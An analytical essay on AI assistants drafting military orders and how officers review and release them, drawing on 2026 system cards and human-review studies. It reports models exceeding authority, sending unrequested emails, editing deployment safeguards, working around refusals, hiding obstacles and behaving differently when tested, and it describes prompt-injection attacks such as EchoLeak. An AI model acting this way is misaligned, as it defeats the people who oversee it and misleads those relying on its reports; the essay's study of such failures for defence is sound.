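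On the second point, the paper's approach is at odds with military convention. It describes responsibility as spread among the designers who set the system's permissions, the commanders who set its limits and the institutions that oversee it. This is a convincing account of how things go wrong, but it would be useless as an entry in a message log, because the purpose of release is to attach one name to one message. A command can investigate everyone who contributed to a failure and still require one named releaser for each message.

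The newest statement of American policy came on 20 November 2026, after President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes several versions of the commitment, including that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, Bessent said that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

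Only the broad version would cover the fuel order, since moving trucks is a military decision, if a small one. That version also has the AI making the decision and a human taking some part in it, whereas under the release convention the officer decides and the software assists. A Treasury secretary's remarks on television are not orders to headquarters staff, and according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

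Read literally, though, the commitment requires only involvement, so a captain who presses "Release" on an unread order has satisfied it. A commander who approved a standing release last month could claim to have satisfied it too, even for messages that no human had seen.

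## Assistants that send without permission

A battalion can write a rule into its assistant's instructions, such as "Never send an order until the captain has approved it". That rule works only if the model follows it, whereas a mail server holds every message from a draft-only account whatever the model does.

A language model reads its instructions as text, along with the captain's request, the operation order and any emails it has opened, and all of it influences what the model does next. A rule can lose its influence in a long session. The model can also misjudge what the rule covers. For example, it might send the new crossroads to the fuel company as a "coordination note" because the rule mentions only orders.

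Written rules still prevent many unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute gave the model difficult computer-security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model left the exercise and attacked outside targets, all of them simulated, in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4 per cent). Disconnecting the network would have reduced the rate to zero.

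### Safeguards within the assistant's reach

A technical control gives little protection if the assistant can change it. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, and had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Another model then looked for misbehaviour and flagged 34 cases (0.063 per cent) as actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 cases for the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

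In one of the 34 cases, a user wanted a helper that would look for failed code checks every hour, fix them and merge the repairs. GPT-6 Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected chat, source-control and task systems, and turned off the setting that required approval for each action. In another case, a user asked to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main version, so the model edited the deployment script to make an exception.

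In both cases the user had asked for a result, and a safeguard blocked or delayed it. A captain who says "get this to the fuel company as fast as you can" creates a similar situation. If the assistant works in the captain's session and the captain can change the approval settings, the assistant may be able to change them too. Administrators should therefore control those settings from an account that the assistant cannot use.

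### Messages nobody asked for

The best-known early case of unrequested email comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025. In a test, the model worked with the records of a fictional drug company and came across evidence of falsified trial data. Its instructions were to act boldly in the service of its values, and it emailed American regulators about the fraud without being asked to. Armies often tell subordinates to use their initiative, and if a staff puts similar wording into an assistant's instructions, the assistant may send messages the staff did not want.

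OpenAI has since measured how often its models take unauthorised actions in office work. The tests place a model in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions are ambiguous, the files and contacts are easy to confuse, and the permissions are complicated, but every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions listing when the model must get the user's approval, such as before sending certain communications. Users get the policy by default.

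| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The rates for single outcomes must come from different sets of tasks, since the older model's rate for transactions is higher than its overall rate.

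The policy reduced unauthorised messages from the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by about a third. Changing the model had a much larger effect, as GPT-6 Astra sent far fewer without the policy than Sol did with it. With the policy, Astra still communicated outside its authority in 1.4 per cent of the relevant tests. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so a battalion should not expect one unauthorised message in every 70. But the ambiguous instructions, similar unit names and complicated permissions in a headquarters at night could also cause mistakes.

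The figures for exfiltration, which means moving data to somewhere it should not go, may matter more to a military user. The policy made no useful difference to GPT-6 Astra's exfiltration rate, possibly because a model requests approval only when it identifies an action as needing it. An assistant that does not identify a table of fuel stocks as sensitive would attach it to an otherwise permitted email without requesting approval.

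OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer and users intend.

Some of this improvement may exist only in tests. A model may behave better when it treats a task as a test than it would in ordinary use, and the newer models show more signs of treating tasks as tests. In the replayed Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned evaluation, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags, so awareness expressed in the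 reasoning does not explain the gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical reading of the November system card, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and regards unchanged scores as falling behind, because people keep giving models harder tasks.

### How reliably agents ask first

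Asking for confirmation is the closest thing most commercial agents have to release. The agent prepares the email, then asks the user whether to send it. In January 2025 OpenAI reported that Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, asked for confirmation in an average of 92 per cent of the cases that required it, across 607 test tasks. At that rate, an assistant preparing 40 messages a day that all needed approval would send about three without asking.

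The later workplace tests do not give a comparable figure because they measure bad outcomes instead of requests for approval. The newer models clearly do better, but the results do not show whether these models ask more often or make fewer mistakes when they do not ask.

An agent can also ask for permission and then act without getting it. In the AISI exercises, GPT-6 Astra often tried to get the user's permission for certain actions (81 per cent), but it sometimes went ahead (27 per cent) after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. The model also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its actions.

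A headquarters produces automated messages all day, so an assistant that emails the captain for approval may get back an out-of-office reply such as "I am off shift until 0600". The assistant could mistake this reply for approval and try to send the message. A mail server that requires the captain's digital signature would not release it, because an out-of-office reply does not contain one.

The assistant also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers its questions. According to OpenAI, when a Codex user does not answer a question, GPT-6 Astra goes ahead on sensible assumptions unless the decision is consequential, in which case it waits. That suits programming, where a developer can usually undo a wrong guess. It also resembles command by negation, except that the model decides which decisions are consequential, and therefore when it can act without an answer. An assistant that has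 not read the artillery's schedule could wrongly treat moving a fuel delivery by half an hour as a small change.

### Working around a refusal

Suppose the server refuses to send the fuel order because the assistant's account can only draft. The assistant should leave the order for the captain, or report that it cannot complete the task. It might instead look for another way to send it.

OpenAI tested whether its models would try to work around barriers in simulated professional settings. Each run began just after the model had met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error or a notice that a policy forbade the content. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to complete the task another way in 64 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the models ran without additional controls that would probably have stopped many of these attempts.

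The models behaved better when the refusal came from a reviewer. In Codex, a second model can check certain commands before they run, block those it considers unsafe, and tell the first model not to try anything similar. After a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command. In 0.3 per cent it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra made no attempts. The two tests used different tasks, so the wording of the refusal may not fully explain the difference. Still, a mail server that replies "This account may only draft. Do not send this order by another route" would be easy to set up and might help.

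If the server refuses a message, the obvious alternative is the company's chat room, provided the assistant can post there. An assistant that treats the refusal as a technical fault could post the message in the room and report that it had informed the company. The restriction therefore has to cover every channel through which the assistant can reach the drivers.

### Obstacles missing from the draft

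An assistant that never sends anything can still mislead the releaser by leaving out what went wrong during drafting. In two tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. One of the tests, "Blocker Deception", appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline gives no point of comparison, so the figure is only a rough indication.

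Two months earlier the trend had been in the other direction. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a task that would normally need a web search, disables the search tool, and checks whether the final answer mentions that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The tests differ, but a staff that had come to rely on GPT-6 Astra to report its problems would have had reason to check again in November.

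Suppose the military police's task at the old crossroads is in an annex to the original order, and the annex will not open when the assistant drafts the fuel order. The assistant writes "No change" in the paragraph on the police and finishes the rest of the order.

The captain sees a complete order in the correct format. The assistant would also have written "No change" if it had read the annex and found nothing to alter, so the captain cannot tell from the page whether it did. The captain could check a wrong grid reference against the map, but has nothing to check when an obstacle is omitted. Because the draft is tidy, the captain has no reason to suspect that the assistant did not read the annex, and would not find the problem without that suspicion.

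A human drafter can also hide a problem, but a sergeant who could not find the annex would probably say so when handing over the draft, if only to avoid blame later. The captain also knows from experience how careful that sergeant is. Rough drafts often contain warnings, such as a blank, a question mark or "MPs to confirm", and an assistant that fills every blank removes them.

Under the US Navy's standard, the captain who signs this order validates a paragraph that nobody has checked, but the record shows an ordinary release.

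OpenAI says the instructions it added to Codex substantially reduced these omissions. A headquarters that uses the same model through other software would benefit only if someone had added similar instructions there, and the model can still fail to follow them. The software that opens files for the assistant is a more dependable source, because it can log the failed attempt to open the annex whether or not the model mentions it.

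### Incoming messages that give instructions

An assistant that reads a command's mail takes in text from anyone who can write to the command. It receives that text in much the same form as its user's requests, and it cannot always distinguish material it should read from instructions it should follow. Someone outside the headquarters can therefore write a message intended to make the assistant act, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection.

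If the assistant can also send messages, an incoming message from a stranger could prompt it to send one from the command's account, perhaps with a valid signature. The command, as originator, would be responsible for what was sent.

A civilian case shows that the danger is practical. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw, named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An outsider could have made the assistant leak internal information by sending a single email, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers. A server that held all outgoing mail for release would not have stopped the leak, because the information would not have left as an email. A command also has to control the other connections through which its assistant can pass data out.

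Models have become much harder to manipulate in this way. In OpenAI's internal tests, in which an automated attacker plants the instructions, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. The success rate of attacks therefore fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

The risk is higher when an attacker can try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, used 1,810 attacks it had collected earlier in 2026. They covered coding, computer use and other tools, and their aims included stealing and destroying data. Gray Swan estimated that the chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts, averaged over the kinds of harm, was 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who knows a headquarters' email address can send it 15 emails in an afternoon. A real attacker might not see which attempts came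 close, but could also design new attacks for the model in use, whereas Gray Swan's collection predated GPT-6 Astra.

The instructions can also come from another agent. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where planted messages encouraged agents to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27 per cent and followed none. If two headquarters let their assistants answer each other's queries, they would create a similar channel, and an attacker who manipulated one assistant could try to reach the other through it.

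A draft-only account limits the damage from an injected email. Any message the email causes the assistant to write stops in the captain's queue, where the captain may notice an unfamiliar addressee or an unexpected attachment. The account gives less protection if the email changes a fact in a legitimate draft. For example, a false report that the road is closed could lead the assistant to draft a correctly addressed and formatted order sending the fuel trucks to a crossroads the email's sender chose. Enemies sent false reports long before AI assistants existed, but someone on the staff used to read the report before writing the order, whereas a captain reviewing an assistant's draft may see only the order.

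## How well people catch errors in drafts written by AI

If a false road report leads an assistant to put the wrong crossroads in a fuel order, the captain who reviews the order may be the last person able to catch the error. Studies of people who review AI output in other fields give mixed results. Doctors discard or rewrite most AI-drafted replies. But paid testers approving a coding agent's commands let a plainly dangerous one through more than eight times in ten. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch.

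### What military trials have measured

No published study appears to have had officers review AI-written orders or other staff products that contained a known number of errors. Without that number, nobody can work out what share of the errors the reviewers caught. The same applies to the brigade staff described in the Modern War Institute article, who found errors but did not have a known total to compare them with.

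Military trials have mostly measured how good the software's plans are. In the US Air Force's 2025 DASH experiments, software and human crews worked on the same planning problems. In the second, the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human planners produced three in 16 minutes. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the experiments, and reports that the errors were subtle.

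The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports an example from the general. A plan might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud, which can stop the weapon's sensor from detecting the target. The weapon and the target are both real, so a planner has to check the weather to find the error.

By the third experiment the software was much better. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the plans that people made. Henley writes for the Air Force wing that took part, and the 97 per cent covers only the best tool. Still, a planner who knew these figures would have good reason to prefer the software's plans to a colleague's. The figures do not show whether that planner would spot the 3 per cent that fail.

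In a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, a team spent about half an hour building on an AI plan before realising that it could not work. The team, on a course for theatre army staff officers, had asked Donovan, a Scale AI system running the GPT-4o model, to solve an operational problem. The plan looked valid but ignored limits on resources. Even after the team discovered that the plan would fail, one player deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay" (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026, *AI Command and Staff*).

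The remark shows that finding an error is not always enough to make everyone reject a plan. The team had already worked out why the plan failed, but one member still treated the software's approval as a reason to keep it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Cadets who received wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

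The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had a guide to wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. After five practice rounds, each cadet did ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some features partly or fully hidden.

After a cadet answered, a supposed team member usually recommended an identification, and the cadet could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, the cadet received no advice.

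For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| Result | Cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
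| Changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, estimated only for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows differ, apparently because they use different denominators. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier rounds with advice. The reported total is close to that, at 516, so the 3.9 per cent appears to include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake. The 8.3 per cent estimate, which also adjusts for differences such as age and AI knowledge, is the better guide to how often cadets gave up a correct answer when the advice was wrong, which was about one time in twelve.

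Kahn and colleagues read the last row as evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to reject a machine's good advice, but the row probably overstates the problem. The AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, so if all 229 failures to switch were rejections, cadets rejected good advice almost nine times in ten. A simpler explanation is that many cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

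However, people can also reject correct output from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as not extensively tested (4.6 per cent). For the public the two figures were almost the same. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate. A battalion that tells its officers an assistant is thoroughly tested should therefore expect them to question it less, and should make sure the claim is true.

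Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also better at the task in practice. In the earlier survey, over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI and lower among those who knew a lot.

The result probably overstates how well an officer would catch errors in an order before releasing it. The cadets answered before seeing the advice, so they had their own judgement to compare it with, whereas the officer sees the finished order first. The cadets also had to settle only one question with two possible answers, while an order contains dozens of facts, with no indication of which one to doubt.

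### Doctors who send replies they did not write

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems now use AI to draft the replies. The doctor sees the draft below the patient's message and can edit it or start from a blank page, and either way the reply goes out in the doctor's name.

The closest well-studied civilian match to message release is the review of software-written text by a professional who has many other duties. The professional is responsible for the result and sends the text to someone who will probably act on it. As in a headquarters, a wrong detail can hurt somebody.

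The doctor's position differs from a releasing officer's in three ways. The doctor is an expert on the subject and can check the patient's record, whereas a watch officer may know little about the supply plan. A patient who finds a reply odd can write back, but a fuel company is supposed to carry out its order. The doctor would also have written the reply personally without the AI, and so is closer to a drafter with a helper than to a separate releasing officer.

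*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. Where hospitals put the tools into daily use, staff ignored most of the drafts. Garcia and colleagues found that clinicians used 20 per cent of drafts on average, and English and colleagues found 12 per cent. Afshar and colleagues recorded 17.5 per cent at first and 35.8 per cent later, after nurses had joined the doctors. In that last study, staff sent only 2.6 per cent of the drafts with little or no editing.

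*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports much the same pattern in later data from 75 staff at a large New York health system, who used 19.4 per cent of the AI's drafts. Use rose from 12 to 20 per cent as the hospital improved the instructions it gave the model.

Dutch clinicians were more willing to start from the draft but kept little of it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages that 100 clinicians sent over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58 per cent of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43 per cent of those, or about a quarter of all the messages.

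One of the Dutch examples shows what a good reviewer adds. A patient who had had norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample. The draft gave a reasonable answer, saying that the virus can remain for up to three weeks and advising the patient to wait until then. The clinician saw that the sample was for a calprotectin test, so she or he advised waiting four weeks instead and explained what would follow if the value was high.

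Reviewing drafts also takes time, which may cancel out the time they save. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues that Hu and colleagues include, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, although the clinicians reported less exhaustion. In New York the drafts shortened the time to a reply by 6.76 per cent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, also finds that time savings were inconsistent and that clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts.

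Newer research suggests that the editing is necessary. Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 real conversations to compare AI drafts with the replies physicians would write. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The comparison doesn't measure how often doctors correct these problems.

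Rewriting a draft doesn't guarantee that a doctor will catch its errors. A doctor can shorten a draft and make it sound kinder but still leave in a wrong dose. Hospital logs record edits and time spent, but not the errors that got through, because nobody noticed them at the time. Doctors also use the drafts that look right to them, so a plausible mistake is more likely to reach a patient than an obvious one.

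In a study by Chen and colleagues, also included in the review by Hu and colleagues, six cancer specialists assessed replies to 100 invented patient messages. About 7 per cent of the AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. When doctors worked from the drafts, their replies became more alike, perhaps because the drafts reminded them of good practice or because they adopted whatever the draft said.

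Careful review can remove a large share of errors. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. In a separate simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

Clinicians who check their own notes have an advantage over the captain because they took part in the conversation the note describes. They also have 4.5 minutes for each note. An officer who spent that long on each of 40 messages a day would need three hours for review.

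### How often people approve an agent's actions

Coding agents provide far more data on approval than hospitals or headquarters do. Many of them run a command or change a file only after the user presses a key to allow it. This resembles one-click release, although most commands matter much less than a military order.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work.

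The difference matters for release because a fragmentary order is more like the plan than the command. It is longer than a command, and the reader cares about what it describes and may well have a view on how to do it. But people often reject a plan only because they want a different one, so the 39 per cent does not measure errors caught. An officer who gets forty short supply messages in a shift may also start to treat them like commands.

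Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed an AI agent's permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. In military terms, those users had given the agent a direct-send right. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests bypassed.

More experienced users are more willing to let an AI agent act without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

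Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of 9 per cent compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed, which is close to command by negation. Part of the change may be due to selection, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove carelessness

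Suppose an assistant drafts 100 orders and three of them contain a serious error. One captain reads all 100 closely and rejects those three. Another captain barely reads them and rejects three at random, which stops 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 bad orders on average. Both captains approve 97 per cent of the orders, but the second lets nearly all of the bad ones through.

Judging an approval rate requires knowing how many proposals deserved rejection. Most of an agent's proposals are probably sound. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, has an automated reviewer that checks actions before they run. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the product, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks. Many routine commands never reach the reviewer, so it would presumably block an even smaller share of all actions.

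Compared with that figure, Claude Code users' 3 per cent rejection rate does not look especially lax. Only a test with planted errors can show whether they reject the right requests.

In a study commissioned by Anthropic, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

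Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as they answered more requests, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" gradually stop paying attention to what they approve.

There is reason to think that real users, and certainly officers, would do better than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study with none of their own files at risk. Some testers may have assumed that this environment could not be harmed. Anthropic also published the figures to support its decision to replace most approval requests with the automated check. It does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random, so the testers who had answered 50 requests may have been the ones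 who clicked fastest.

Even allowing generously for all of that, 13.6 per cent is very low for a danger shown on screen to someone whose only task at that moment was to allow or refuse it. An officer's forty messages would at least arrive over a whole day, and the officer would know the people who had to carry them out, but it is unknown how much difference that makes.

A better assistant could make its remaining errors harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera, in a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The better system can still be safer overall. If an assistant's error rate falls from ten orders in 100 to one, and the share of errors the captain catches falls from 80 per cent to 20, the number of bad orders sent still drops from 2 to 0.8 per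 100. But the captain's review then stops very few bad orders, and the command depends almost entirely on the assistant.

### Wrong facts and missing ones

How easily a captain can find an error depends on where the evidence of it is.

| Kind of error | Example in the fuel order | What the captain needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact visible in the text | One paragraph says 1400 and another says 1500 | Only the order, and enough attention |
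| A wrong fact that only another document reveals | The crossroads exists, but the company's route does not pass it | The company's route |
| An omission | Nothing tells the military police to move | The knowledge that they had a task |

Readers need only attention to find a visible error, but their attention seems to run out. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test was visible, and so were the aircraft features in the easier rounds at West Point. The cadets, who had one picture to examine and had already committed to an answer, resisted most of the wrong advice, but the testers, who were trying to get on with another job, did not.

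Reading an order more slowly will not reveal an error if the evidence for it is in another document. A reviewer would need the weather forecast to know that cloud will make an infrared weapon ineffective, and the limits that made the War College team's plan unworkable were in its list of resources. Similarly, if an order cites a real regulation with the wrong revision letter, the mistake is visible only to someone who checks the current edition.

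*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants did several tasks with an AI instructed to make errors. In one task, they had 15 minutes to summarise an article, and the AI was told to insert 11 errors. For example, where the article said that sneezing flushes out particulates, the AI might write that it flushes out cells. Participants could check the AI's text against the article, but if they challenged an error, the AI defended it. Other tasks included planning a trip, for which the AI supplied invented locations and wrong admission prices.

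*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that the logs of its 77 participants showed clear differences in method. People who accepted few errors first made sure they understood the task, then worked through the material in detail. Those who accepted many skipped that first step and pasted whole paragraphs from the AI. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

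Those participants had some sense that a statement was wrong and had the source available, but they accepted the AI's version. A captain with a vague doubt about a crossroads and only three minutes to spare could easily do the same, especially if the assistant gives a confident explanation.

People probably miss omissions more than any other kind of error. *For the record* draws this conclusion from simulation studies of clinical notes, and suggests that this happens because the reviewer has to notice that something is absent instead of correcting something that is there. The mistaken "No change" in the fuel order's paragraph on the military police is an error of this kind.

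The evidence for this ranking is thinner than the evidence that people miss errors in general, because no experiment behind it tested the same reviewers on all three kinds of error. The West Point study could not test omissions, since the cadets could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Omissions are also hard to count outside an experiment, because whoever compiles the list of errors may miss the same ones the reviewer missed.

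This happened at the War College on 1 July 2025. Students on the basic course for Army strategists were writing policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyber-attack, with the AI Donovan available to help. Neither the students' papers nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as proof that generative AI cannot reason beyond its data, but one exercise with an old model is far from enough to show that.

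The lead facilitator noticed that Taiwan was missing from the proposals because students had stopped raising the subject once it dropped out of the news. A reviewer could have compared the proposals with the scenario line by line and found no fault, because the scenario didn't mention Taiwan either. Similarly, an officer who has seen fifty fuel orders might ask about the military police without being able to point to anything wrong on the page.

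## What is lost when release is a single click

Suppose the fuel order goes out without mentioning the military police, and an investigator wants to know what the captain did before sending it. The captain used one-click release, in which the assistant finishes the draft and the officer only presses a button. The message system records the account name, the time and the exact text. This record is good evidence that the command sent the order, but weak evidence that anyone considered it first.

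### The eight duties and the record of a click

The table compares this record with the eight duties that the Combined Communications-Electronics Board gives a releasing officer.

| Duty | What the record contains | What an investigator has to presume |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the message is necessary | A sent message | That the officer considered a telephone call, a letter or sending nothing |
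| 2. Check the type and addressees | The final address list | That the officer looked at the list and knew why each addressee was on it |
| 3. Ensure the prescribed form | The finished form, which software can check | Very little |
| 4. Ensure the text follows the drafting rules | The text, which anyone can check later | That the officer read it for ambiguity |
| 5. Determine the classification | The marking | That the officer determined it, or at least agreed with it |
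| 6. Determine the precedence | The level | That the officer weighed the urgency for the addressees |
| 7. Authorise the message | Approval of this text, from this account, at this time | That the officer was the one using the account |
| 8. Forward it for transmission | The time it entered the system | Nothing |

An investigator can use the stored text to check the results of duties 3 and 4, regardless of who carried them out. For duties 1, 2, 5 and 6, the record shows the outcome but not whether a person decided it. For example, an order marked Priority looks the same whether the captain weighed its urgency or never looked at the box.

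A paper message form sometimes preserved more evidence of the releasing officer's review than a click does. If the officer crossed out IMMEDIATE and wrote PRIORITY above it, the form showed that somebody had thought about the urgency. Software can save a change like this too, but an officer who reads a draft, agrees with all of it and releases it leaves the same record as one who releases it without reading it.

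### How review gets thinner

A headquarters can lose most of its review without anyone deciding to give it up. Preparing a message used to take care of some of the releasing officer's duties. A captain who worked out a fuel order with a sergeant had to decide who needed it, and so had thought about the addressees before signing. When an AI assistant delivers a complete order, the captain learns about such choices only by looking for them.

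Filled-in boxes make this worse, because the captain only has to leave them alone. Under the Board's normal rule, addressees who receive a message only for information get it at Routine. Suppose the assistant marks the fuel order Priority for both the company, which has to act on it, and brigade headquarters, which receives it only for information. To catch the error, the captain has to notice that the two boxes contain the same word and remember that they usually shouldn't.

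The assistant can also add addressees with no extra work for itself or the captain. The Board warns that over-addressing can seriously overload communications, and it wants messages to several addressees kept to a minimum because processing them causes delay. Modern networks can easily carry the extra copies, but someone at each headquarters still has to read them.

The position of the button matters too. In Isode's Harrier, the releaser sees the message and the "Release" button in the same view. This is convenient and better than putting the button in a list of unopened messages. But if an order is longer than the screen, an officer can release it after reading only the visible part.

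Easier drafting increases the number of messages. When an order took a sergeant half an hour to write, the effort discouraged unnecessary ones, so the releaser's first duty, deciding whether a message was necessary, was partly done before the form arrived. An assistant can write a fuel order, a reminder about it and a summary of both in under a minute, so that decision now falls entirely on the releaser.

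A health insurer's system for rejecting claims shows how brief review can become. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that a computer at Cigna flagged claims for tests and procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

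The denial letters carried a doctor's signature. One patient, himself a physician, appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test for vitamin D. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was created to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them.

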